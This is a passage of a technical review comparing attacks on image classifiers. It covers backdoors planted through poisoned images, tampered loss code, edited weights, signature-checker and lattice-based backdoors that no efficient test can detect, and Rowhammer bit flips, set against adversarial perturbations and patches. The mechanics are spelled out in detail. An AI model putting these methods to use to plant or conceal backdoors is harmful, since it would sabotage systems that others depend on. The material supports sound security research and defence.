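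Gao and colleagues also classify attacks by when they happen, dividing the making of a model into stages from collecting data to using the finished product. Adversarial examples and universal patches occur only in the last stage. Conventional poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy in general, occurs while data is being collected and prepared. Attackers can insert backdoors at every stage except testing, when they need the model to behave well.

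Gao and colleagues identify six ways to backdoor a model. An attacker may tamper with shared code, train the model on a customer's behalf, publish a backdoored model for others to build on, or add poisoned examples to data that a developer gathers from outside. In collaborative training, where many participants contribute updates and the central server cannot see their data, a few dishonest participants may be enough. After deployment, an attacker may also flip bits in the computer's memory.

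These routes require different kinds of access. According to Gao and colleagues, the easiest way to plant a backdoor is to train the model on a customer's behalf, because the attacker controls the data, the trigger and the training. Tampering with shared code requires the least access to any particular victim and could affect the most victims. Yuan and colleagues' table marks both routes "false" under "no model modification".

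Vassilev and colleagues draw a broader division in the 2025 edition of the official US taxonomy, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They separate attacks during training, which they call poisoning, from attacks on a deployed model, which include evasion. Within each stage, they classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Backdoors, patches and perturbations share the goal of an "integrity violation", meaning that the system produces the wrong output to suit the attacker, so the attacker's capabilities separate them.

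The taxonomy lists six capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents attackers from choosing the labels of training examples they add. An evasion attacker needs to control the inputs at deployment. A typical backdoor attacker must also control training data, and Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require both.

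That description fits Gu and colleagues' Post-it attack but not the "Ed Wood" backdoor, whose attacker controls neither the reviews nor the training data. The taxonomy partly covers this case, since elsewhere it includes backdoors planted through source code.

Bit-flip attacks are hard to classify in any scheme with only two stages, because the attacker changes the model after training. Bai and colleagues put them in a separate category, "weight attacks", which change the model's parameters at deployment. They distinguish these from adversarial attacks, which change a test image at inference, and backdoor attacks, which change training data during training. Yet their own attack with 3.4 bit flips makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears, so it is a weight attack by stage but a backdoor by behaviour.

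*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) covers backdoors, weight attacks and adversarial examples together, across five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. It combines them because researchers have developed defences against each kind of attack separately, which makes it difficult to judge how well a system would withstand all of them.

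A more recent survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), gives a good reason for sorting attacks by route. If the attacker has changed the weights, a defence that inspects incoming data may find nothing unusual. The survey covers attacks that slow a model down, but this point also applies to attacks that cause wrong labels. The survey adds that some controls work whatever the route. For example, a fixed limit on the length of a language model's answer stops an attack that would keep it writing forever. Misclassification has no such simple remedy, because a wrong label looks just like a right one and takes no longer to produce.

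### Where the accounts part

The simplest disagreement is over what counts as changing the model. Yuan and colleagues count any interference with the weights or training data, however slight. Pang and colleagues treat the change as a matter of degree and measure it by its effect on other images. The access-based schemes distinguish changes by who made them, how and when. A developer who buys a finished model and one who trains on pictures from the internet face different attackers, and a single "false" in the table does not distinguish between those attackers.

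PatchBackdoor is an example of this disagreement. The table marks the victim model as unmodified because the attacker does not change the weights. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, the attack should count as evasion, because the attacker controls only what the deployed model receives. But the attacker's fixed pattern p is present in every picture, so the whole system computes g(x) = f(x ⊕ p; θ), and if the attack works, g behaves as a backdoored model would. Even if they agree on every fact about the attack, someone who defines a backdoor by the system's behaviour will say that the attacker has installed one, while someone who defines it by access will call the attack a patch with an extra condition.

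The accounts differ more substantially over what it means to choose the trigger. Yuan and colleagues' table lists free choice as an advantage. In the joint optimisation, the trigger is also computed, and an attacker who settles on a pattern in advance loses some effectiveness. The comparison with TrojanNN shows how large that loss can be, at least for small or faint triggers in image files. These positions are compatible, because a backdoor attacker may be free to use a yellow square and still get better results from a computed pattern. A success rate obtained with a computed trigger is therefore poor evidence of what an arbitrary one would achieve.

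The access-based account explains the backdoor attacker's free choice of trigger as a consequence of write access to the model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* observes that someone making an adversarial example has to analyse the model to find a feature that it associates with the desired label, while a backdoor attacker adds such a feature during training. If this account is right, the first two columns of Yuan and colleagues' table are not independent, which would explain why the older attacks have opposite marks in them. PatchBackdoor is interesting largely because it claims to break this connection by letting an attacker with only read access choose the trigger.

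The last disagreement is about whether physical feasibility belongs to a category or to an individual attack. Yuan and colleagues give each category one mark for physical feasibility. Vassilev and colleagues treat "physically realizable attacks" as a group within evasion, alongside attacks that work only on files. Their examples include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. Gao and colleagues likewise distinguish digital from physical attacks within the backdoor family. They warn that an invisible trigger is unlikely to survive changes in angle, distance and light, and that it cannot be arbitrary.

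The joint optimisation has no term for a camera, but one is easy to add. Vassilev and colleagues mention expectation over transformation, which computes a pattern that works on average across changes such as a new angle or viewpoint. To use it here, the attacker would replace ℓ(x, t; θ) with its average over many simulated views of x. Whether a solution exists would then depend on the model, the range of views and the limit ε. Because a perturbation that fails under a tight limit might succeed under a looser one, a single mark for all perturbations leaves out the effect of ε.

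## Whether the attack changes the model

An attacker needs write access to plant a backdoor, and can use it in ways that range from mislabelling thousands of training pictures to flipping a single bit in a computer's memory.

### Mislabelled training images

In Gu and colleagues' main scenario, a customer sends a network's architecture to an outside trainer and receives the finished weights. Because the customer has fixed the architecture, a dishonest trainer can't simply add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer when it appears. The trainer must instead find weights that make the original network give normal answers when the trigger is absent and the attacker's answers when it is present.

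Ordinary training can find such weights. The trainer copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label. Write F(x; θ) for the model's scores and ℓ for the loss. Training then has one of two objectives:

- Honest training: minimize the sum of ℓ(F(x; θ), y) over all training images.
- Poisoned training: minimize the same sum plus the sum of ℓ(F(x ⊕ t; θ), y*) over the doctored copies.

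The training algorithm is the same in both cases. The weights that best fit the poisoned objective give the correct label for clean images and y* for images with the trigger. These two requirements hardly conflict as long as the trigger never appears in normal images.

Gu and colleagues first tested the backdoor attack on handwritten digits, using a network with 99.5% accuracy. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the normal images. They tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the images with the trigger failed to get the attacker's label. In a harder version, the trigger made the model report the next digit up more than 99% of the time, and the average error on clean images fell from 0.50% to 0.48%.

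The traffic-sign experiments used the same method on a set of 8,612 photographs. When the trigger was a picture of a flower, the model classified 93.7% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 90.2%, slightly higher than the honestly trained model's.

The attacker in these experiments had more power than data poisoning requires, though they are often cited as examples of it. In some of the digit experiments, training did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed settings such as the step size. An outside trainer can change those settings, but someone who only contributes images cannot. The digit attack still worked when doctored images made up 10% of the training set, which is a small share for a trainer but a very large one for a contributor.

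### Correctly labelled images

A person checking the training set could spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". To avoid this, an attacker can use clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels alone and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. If many of the speed-limit signs in the training set carry a yellow square, the model may come to treat the square as evidence of a speed limit. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, cite an early attack of this kind on image classifiers, published by Barni, Kallas and Tondi in 2019.

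An attacker who keeps the labels correct needs less access, but each image has less effect. With the usual loss for classifiers, an image pushes the last layer's weights towards its label in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the model's current confidence in that label. Suppose the model already classifies signs well and gives a stop sign marked with the square only a 1% chance of being a speed limit. Labelling that image "speed limit" produces a push of 0.99. A marked speed-limit sign with the correct label, which the model already recognises with 99% confidence, produces a push of only 0.01, so training on it does little to make the model rely on the square.

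One remedy is to make the sign harder to recognise, so that the trigger becomes the easier clue. Computing that distortion usually requires a substitute model, so an attacker who changes only the images may still need access to a model.

### Training code

A developer can check every image and label and still train a backdoored model if someone has tampered with the training code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the attacker alters only the loss computation and knows little more than the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data.

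While the model trains, the altered code adds the trigger to images, assigns the attacker's labels and computes a second loss. It then returns a combined loss in place of the normal one:

ℓ_blind = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_m* + α₂ℓ_ev

Here ℓ_m is the normal loss, ℓ_m* is the backdoor's loss and ℓ_ev is an optional term that helps the model evade known defences. The rest of the program stays the same. Because the code creates the doctored images during training, a search of the stored training set would not find them.

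The weights α are hard to choose. If they are badly wrong, the model fails at either its normal task or the backdoor, and the attacker cannot watch the training and correct them. The code therefore recalculates the weights itself, using the non-negative values that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if there are two losses whose gradients are at right angles, and the backdoor's gradient is three times as long, the normal loss gets a weight of 0.9 and the backdoor's loss gets 0.1. A small training step then lowers both losses by almost exactly the same amount.

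This method produced the backdoor that made a model add or multiply two handwritten digits. The code change is small, and the usual tests in 2020 would probably have missed it. Three of the most popular code libraries for training models tested only the shape of the loss (for example, whether it was a single number), not its value.

### Weights and architecture

An attacker who has the finished model can edit its weights directly, as in the linear example. Gu and colleagues did this to strengthen a backdoor in a model that read US traffic signs. In their scenario, a customer downloads the model, keeps its convolutional layers, which detect visual features, and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs.

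The backdoor partly survived retraining. The adapted model had 74.9% accuracy on clean inputs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from an original without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. The attacker could no longer rely on getting a particular wrong label, because retraining had replaced the layers that produced the label.

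Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the US model that were active only when the trigger was present. Multiplying the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the customer downloaded the model lowered the Swedish model's accuracy to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean images. The abstract's claim that the trigger lowers accuracy by 25% on average fits this strengthened backdoor. The backdoor had a much smaller effect when the weights were left unchanged.

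An attacker who also supplies the architecture can use the two-network design that Gu and colleagues had to rule out. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a version based on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

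The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker determines the output. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier otherwise behaves as before. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

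With a suitable signature scheme, the checker fits into four layers, so adding it does not deepen a network that already has at least four.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a signature backdoor in a model from any training procedure, and that no efficient algorithm can detect it by only querying the model. Even someone who can read the whole model cannot efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

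That person might still notice the signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it. Their other result covers inspectors who can see everything, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. In the main example, the model has one hidden layer and two possible answers, given by the sign of this sum:

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

The training algorithm draws the numbers g and b at random and trains only the weights w. The attacker follows the algorithm on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(a + π) = −cos(a), every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

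Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect these problems to be hard even for quantum computers and are basing new codes on them. If the problems are as hard as believed, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when given the complete model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

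The proof doesn't cover the deep networks in most image classifiers, because those train all their layers and training might destroy the secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave that question open. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also steal the backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, but Goldwasser and colleagues had no construction that combined its protection with invisibility to a full inspection. Both kinds of backdoor require precise numerical changes to the input, so neither proof covers a sticker seen through a camera.

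The results do not mean that poisoned training data is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that it can usually be detected, because existing statistical tests can pick up the traces it leaves. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a similar claim more firmly in its title.

### Bits in a running computer

An attacker can also change the model while it is in use. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can drain charge from the next row until some of its bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker needs to run a program on the same machine but does not need permission to write to the model.

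Early backdoors of this kind required many flips, which is difficult because only some cells are vulnerable. Li and colleagues designed OneFlip, which needs a single flip in a model that stores its weights as 32-bit numbers. Each such number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the fraction, and its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The weight 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0.5. Flipping the lowest exponent bit raises the exponent to 127 and the weight to 1.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit would raise the weight to about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and wreck the model. The attacker therefore looks for a weight in the last layer that one flip will push just above 1, making it larger than its neighbours without much effect on how the model classifies clean images.

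That weight connects one neuron to the attacker's target class. The attacker then computes a trigger that makes the neuron unusually active. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the neuron's output rises from 0.1 to 10, so the altered weight adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the target's score. The other classes gain less because their weights from the same neuron are smaller. Suitable weights are common; in a model for CIFAR-10, 789 of the 5,120 weights in the last layer had the right pattern of bits.

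Across four image sets, OneFlip had an average success rate of 99.6% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points. The attack needed both the flip and the trigger. The trigger alone produced the target label at most about 14% of the time on average, and on CIFAR-10 the flip alone did so about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

Li and colleagues also computed universal perturbations for the unmodified models, using the same number of sample images, and these succeeded only 29% to 56% of the time. The result suggests that write access to a single bit can make an attack much more successful, though the experiment does not establish which kind of pattern a person would notice more easily.

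*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports a similar attack on quantized models, which store weights as small integers to save memory. The attack's average success rate was 98.9%, and accuracy on clean inputs did not fall on average.

Single-bit attacks look less reliable in more recent tests. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OneFlip on memory modules from three manufacturers. Hammering a row tends to flip other bits besides the intended one, and the number varies by module. OneFlip worked well for a small network on the SK Hynix module, but on the Samsung module its success rate was 66.7% and the network's clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.2%. With a larger network on the Micron module, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 52.5%. A developer would probably notice losses this large. Roy and colleagues were comparing OneFlip with their own attack,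 so an independent repeat would be useful.

Their alternative maps which bits will flip in the particular module, then designs the backdoor around all of them. *BridgeHammer* (2026) takes the same approach. Roy and colleagues report success rates of about 90% and clean accuracy above 83% on all three modules.

However, over half of that success comes from the trigger alone, a computed pattern that covers about a tenth of the image. In one set of tests, the trigger without the flipped bits fooled a full-precision model 49% of the time and a quantized one 62% of the time. With the flips, the rates were 90% and 95%. The attack is a backdoor by the usual definition, since the attacker changes the weights, but its trigger is effectively an adversarial patch.

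### What the other attacks need instead

Perturbations and patches require only read access to the model, which developers often provide themselves. In their ImageNet test, Li and colleagues attacked a model that the makers of the PyTorch library publish for anyone to download. If a company uses such a model unchanged, any attacker can study an exact copy, even if nobody has tampered with the company's model.

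Another difference is who can exploit the weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may find and use a naturally occurring adversarial example, while their backdoors work only for someone who has the key. They also require a smaller change to the input. In an input of d numbers, the natural kind typically needs a change of about √d, whereas the backdoor needs about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. (This ε is an exponent, not the limit on a perturbation.)

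The table compares what each attacker has to read, write and put in front of the model.

| Attack | Reads | Writes | Puts in the image or scene | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Gradients, query results or a substitute model | Nothing | A small computed change | During use |
| Adversarial patch | Gradients, query results or a substitute model | Nothing | A computed pattern in one region | During use |
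| Backdoor through mislabelled images | The task and its labels | Training images and labels | The trigger | Before training, then during use |
| Backdoor through correctly labelled images | The task, and often a substitute model | Training images | The trigger | Before training, then during use |
| Backdoor through training code | The task and likely architectures | The loss computation | The trigger, or nothing if it occurs naturally | Before training, and sometimes during use |
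| Backdoor through edited weights | The finished model | Weights | The trigger | After training, then during use |
| Backdoor through an added signature checker | The finished model | Architecture | A valid signature | After training, then during use |
| Backdoor through random numbers | The training algorithm | The random numbers it uses | A secret key added to the input | At the start of training, then during use |
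| Backdoor through bit flips | The weights, some sample images and the memory's weak cells | Bits in memory | A computed trigger | During use |

### How much one "false" covers

The column is accurate. Every backdoor in the table requires someone to interfere with the model or the process that made it, and ordinary perturbations and patches do not. But the column describes the model's history, which examining the finished model may not reveal. With the tampered random numbers, no efficient examination could reveal it. Bit flips leave the file on disk correct, and the altered copy disappears when the operator reloads the model.

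The column also does not show how powerful the attacker must be. An attacker who posts pictures online cannot control whether the pictures end up in a training set, while one with access to a company's build system can alter the loss for every model trained with the company's software.

Yuan and colleagues describe two precautions, collecting data in-house and locking the finished weights. These are enough only if the developer also controls the training code, the source of randomness and the computer that runs the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a customer could supply the data and verify every step of the training algorithm, yet still receive a backdoored model if the trainer chose the random numbers.

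Read-only storage does not fully protect against bit flips either, because a computer normally copies the weights into working memory to run the model. Still, the attacker needs a copy of the model and a program on the same physical machine. Li and colleagues conclude that the practical risk "remains low". Shared cloud servers are more exposed than a computer sealed inside a car.

A developer who collects images from the web gives up some control over the data, but *BadNets* does not show that a stranger could easily exploit this. Gu and colleagues' attack on a digit classifier worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned. In ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million training images, that share would be about 120,000. An attacker might need fewer, but *BadNets* does not establish how few would be enough in a large collection, especially if the attacker cannot choose the labels.

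Downloaded models are risky to trust because a backdoor can keep some of its effect after the customer retrains part of the network, as the Swedish sign experiment showed. Gu and colleagues also examined how people obtained models from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection in 2017, and found that an attacker could often have substituted a backdoored version.

More retraining might remove a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it cannot guarantee this in general. Anyone who supplies a network can rewrite it with one extra layer, keeping it roughly the same size, so that it gives the same answers but standard gradient training doesn't change it. The backdoor would then survive retraining, although a customer might become suspicious when hours of it had no effect.

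## Whether the attacker can choose the trigger

Yuan and colleagues mark "arbitrary trigger" true for backdoors and false for patches and perturbations. Since "arbitrary" can mean several things, each attack needs a separate mark for three freedoms:

- Appearance: the attacker decides what the trigger looks like.
- Reuse: one trigger works on any image.
- Timing: the attacker decides when the error happens.

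| Attack | Appearance | Reuse | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation for one image | No | No | Yes, if the attacker can edit the image |
| Universal perturbation | No | Most images | Yes, if the attacker can edit the image |
| Adversarial patch | Partly | Most images, if the patch is large enough | By adding or removing the patch |
| Backdoor with an added trigger | Yes, within limits | Usually | By adding or removing the trigger |
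| Backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger | Yes, within limits | Usually | No |

Except for patches that need a signal to take effect, patches and backdoors hardly differ in reuse or timing, because either kind of sticker works as soon as it is put up. The two attacks therefore differ mainly in the sticker's appearance.

### How the gradient determines a perturbation

Suppose an attacker may change each of an image's n numbers by at most ε. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th number, a small change δ alters the loss by roughly

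g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker raises this sum most by setting δᵢ to +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and to −ε wherever it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ))

The attacker chooses ε and the label in the loss, and the model and the image determine everything else.

The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. In the earlier linear example, the attacker had to change 100 pixels by 0.12 each. With 10,000 pixels, weights of the same size and the same starting score, changing each pixel by 0.0012 would be enough. In a test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images altered by this method, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

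An attacker who instead adds a picture of their choice, scaled down to the same ε, loses nearly all of this effect, because some of the picture's pixels raise the loss and others lower it. If the signs were random and the gradients equal in size, the typical change in the loss would be 1/√n of the change from the computed pattern, where n is the number of values in the image. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the chosen picture would be almost 400 times weaker. Real pictures are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

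The gradient still leaves some room. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a change only has to point broadly the same way as the gradient, as long as ε is large enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, explored this room with projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient-sign step:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(xₖ, y; θ)))

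The attacker starts from a random point within ε of the original image, takes a small step of size α, and applies Π, which brings any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new point and takes another step, continuing until the loss stops rising.

Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The resulting perturbations had nearly identical final losses but lay about as far apart as random points within the limit, at angles close to 90 degrees. An attacker can thus find many equally good perturbations for one image, but the search determines what they look like unless the attacker adds a requirement on their appearance.

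### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single v, with no entry larger than ε, such that f(x + v; θ) ≠ f(x; θ) for most images x. Their algorithm builds v gradually:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image in a sample.
2. If adding v does not yet change the model's label for that image, find the smallest extra change that does.
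3. Add the extra change to v, and cut v back to the limit if it has grown too large.
4. Move on to the next image, and go through the sample repeatedly until v changes the label of a large enough share of the images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations for six networks, using 10,000 images for each and changing pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 test images, depending on the network. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels in one network.

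Taking the sample in a different order gave a visibly different perturbation, so v is not unique either. However, the attacker could not choose which wrong labels the images received. Most altered images were classified into a few "dominant" classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not specify in advance. They suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images.

### What a patch attacker can choose

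Brown and colleagues put the target class into the objective. If A(p, x, l, r) is the image x with the patch p at location l, after a rotation or rescaling r, the attacker looks for the p that does the following:

- Maximize the average of log P(y* | A(p, x, l, r)) over random images, locations and transformations.

Here P is the model's confidence in the target y*. At each step the attacker draws a random image, inserts the current patch at a random place, angle and size, and computes the gradient of log P with respect to the patch's pixels only. The attacker then changes those pixels slightly to raise the confidence, and repeats the process with another image. (Attackers who need the patch to work through a camera can average over lighting and printing as well.)

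The attacker chooses the target class y* before the search begins and can use a mask to give the patch any outline. The search determines the colours inside that outline. Because the search averages over many locations, the attacker can decide later where to put the patch. As a control, Brown and colleagues inserted an ordinary picture of a toaster, which made models output "toaster" much less often than the computed patches did. They argue that a classifier has to name one object in a scene that may hold several, so it learns to pick the most prominent, and a computed patch can be more prominent to the model than any real object.

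Even the attacker's choice of target class has limits. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen class of small photographs. This fooled the model every time when the target was a frog or a truck, but only 24.7% of the time when it was an airplane. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports that the success of some patch attacks also varied considerably with the target class, and that the same patch could have different effects on different products.

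Brown and colleagues point to earlier work in which changing one pixel of a 32-by-32 image was enough to fool a model on most images, when the attacker computed the change separately for each image and accepted any wrong label. A reusable patch, which must produce one chosen label on any image wherever it is placed in the picture, has to be much larger.

### Patches that resemble ordinary pictures

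A patch attacker can regain some control over the patch's appearance by starting from a chosen picture and limiting how far the patch may depart from it. Brown and colleagues did this with a tie-dye peace sign and report that the disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness.

In the linear example, such a limit forces the attacker to use a larger patch. A plain grey sticker on 20 pixels lowers the stop sign's score from 1.0 to 0.8. If the attacker may also shift each grey pixel by up to 0.1, the score falls to 0.6, which still means a stop sign. To make the score negative, the attacker must either shift the pixels by more than 0.4, which leaves little of the grey, or keep the limit of 0.1 and cover more than 50 of the 100 pixels.

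Recent work describes the same trade-off in real networks. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), attackers who don't restrict a patch's content can use a smaller patch and place it more flexibly, but such patches are conspicuous. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* notes that requiring a patch to look natural shrinks the set of patterns the attacker can search.

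In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a generator network that turns an ordinary "seed" picture into a patch. The generator's loss rewards the target label and penalizes differences between the patch and the seed, both in their pixels and in the features that a separate network extracts from them. The attack also uses a substitute model to find the part of each image that matters most for the target class, and puts the patch there.

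The patch's success depended heavily on its location. Against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on a 224-by-224 image succeeded 97.75% of the time at the recommended spot, 4.98% at a random one and 4.75% in the centre. With a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, the rates were 99.98% at the recommended spot and 8.73% at a random one. In these tests the attacker had a more natural-looking patch than Brown and colleagues' attacker, but less freedom to choose where to put it.

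The figures need independent confirmation. According to the abstract, success rates are "consistently" above 99%, but several of the reported results are lower. For one model, the recommended spot gave 33% while the centre gave 98%. The comparison also measures how much a bad location reduces the success rate, rather than how much making the trigger look natural reduces it. Measuring the latter would require running the same attack without the two resemblance penalties.

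*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) comes closer to measuring how much looking natural weakens an attack. The attack imitates damage to traffic signs, and 32 people rated the altered signs almost as natural as real ones. Increasing the severity of the damage, which a single setting controls, raised the success rate but made the sign look less like the clean original. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), camouflage that was required to look natural still worked overall but was less effective at certain viewing angles.

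Answering "false" for patches is too strict, because the attacker can make a patch resemble peeling paint or tie-dye. However, the details that change the model's output still come from the model itself.

### Why a backdoor's trigger is free

Write access lets a backdoor attacker teach the model a new trigger, and the linear example shows how. Let q be the model's confidence that an image shows a stop sign, and let z be 1 if the training label is "stop sign" and 0 if it is "speed limit". With the usual loss, one training step of size η changes the weight wᵢ of a pixel xᵢ by

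η(z − q)xᵢ

The corner pixel is 0 in every clean image, so clean images never change its weight. In a doctored stop sign the corner pixel is 1 and the label is "speed limit", so each step changes the weight by −ηq. At first q is about 0.73. The weight keeps falling until the corner pixel alone is enough to make the model output "speed limit". Doctored images also change the other weights, but clean images of stop signs counteract those changes.

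This calculation does not depend on how the corner pixel affected the model's output before the attack, so the attacker could have used another pixel that is always dark, or linked the same pixel to a different label.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* shows this freedom on ImageNet. The attack code added a trigger to images while a pretrained network trained for five more rounds, with "hen" as the randomly chosen target label. With a single altered pixel as the trigger, the network classified 99% of triggered images as "hen", and its clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.9%. A nine-pixel pattern also reached 99%, with no loss of clean accuracy. A toy Android figure, which the code represented during training as green and yellow rectangles, reached 99% too but lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The single-pixel backdoor uses the same pixel for every image, whereas the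 one-pixel attack that Brown and colleagues mention requires a new computation for each.

Attackers have chosen many kinds of trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes several, most of which fit the mask formula from Pang and colleagues' joint attack, where r is the trigger's pattern and m is its opacity at each pixel. A blended trigger has a low m over the whole picture, so a cartoon or random pattern shows through faintly, at up to 20% strength. Another attack uses an r and m that imitate a reflection in glass.

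In an input-dependent backdoor, m and r change from image to image. One such attack uses two generator networks, one that draws the pattern and one that sets its shape and position. Another slightly warps every image by the same rule, which changes the pixels differently in each. The attacker chooses a rule instead of a fixed pattern and must apply it to each image, usually by editing the file.

A semantic trigger is a feature that already appears in some unedited scenes, such as a car of a rare colour. If the training set has too few examples, the attacker can make more by adding the feature to ordinary images. A composite trigger also uses familiar content. In Tao and colleagues' example, an airplane in a picture of a car makes the model classify the picture as "cat".

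### Limits on a backdoor's trigger

The weight formula also shows that the attacker must choose a trigger that changes the numbers reaching the model. If the corner pixel is already white in the clean picture, turning it white does nothing. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* notes that white pixels do not work as triggers in photographs of the Arctic. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly what kind of images the model will receive, but does not need the images themselves. A camera limits the choice further, and some physical objects make poor triggers.

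The trigger also has to be rare in clean data, so plain red would not work for a model that recognizes stop signs. Suppose clean stop signs with a lit corner are as common in the training set as doctored ones. Each clean image changes the corner's weight by +η(1 − q) and each doctored image by −ηq. These changes cancel when q is 0.5, so the model gives both labels equal probability. No training method can avoid this, because the same image appears with both the correct label and the attacker's label. A common trigger would also cause obvious errors during validation, which would reveal the backdoor.

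Finally, the model must be able to learn both the trigger and the behaviour that goes with it. A linear model cannot learn to react only when exactly one of two corner pixels is lit, because it adds up the effect of each pixel separately. A deep network can, but it may still learn some behaviours poorly. The face-counting model learned its single-pixel trigger easily, but it identified people correctly only 62% of the time when triggered. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* attributes the low accuracy to the difficulty of the task, an architecture not designed for it and very uneven training data, in which more than 22,000 images showed none of the four people the model had to identify.

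### Triggers that nobody planted

Tao and colleagues raise a more basic challenge to the "arbitrary trigger" column. They searched normally trained models for fixed changes that would make the model give most images one chosen label without changing what a person would recognize in them. They call these changes natural backdoors and found 315 in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Forty of the models classified images, and most of the rest handled text.

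Tao and colleagues search for a change g in much the same way as one searches for a patch. They minimize the average of ℓ(g(x), y*; θ) plus a penalty that rises steeply as the size of the change approaches a limit. Size means the number of altered pixels for a sticker, the maximum opacity for a blended pattern, and a distance between features extracted from the original and filtered images for a colour filter. They set each limit by the size of the corresponding planted trigger.

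A patch found in one ImageNet model covered 0.9% of the picture and sent 93.82% of the 50,000 test images to the target label. The planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. The table gives average results for 20 models that sort small photographs into ten classes.

| Kind of trigger | Average success without any planted backdoor |
|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Colour style resembling sunrise | 89.78% |
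| Fixed patch | 88.31% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% |
| Patch that changes with the image | 83.58% |
| Photo filter | 67.99% |
| Warping | 31.50% |

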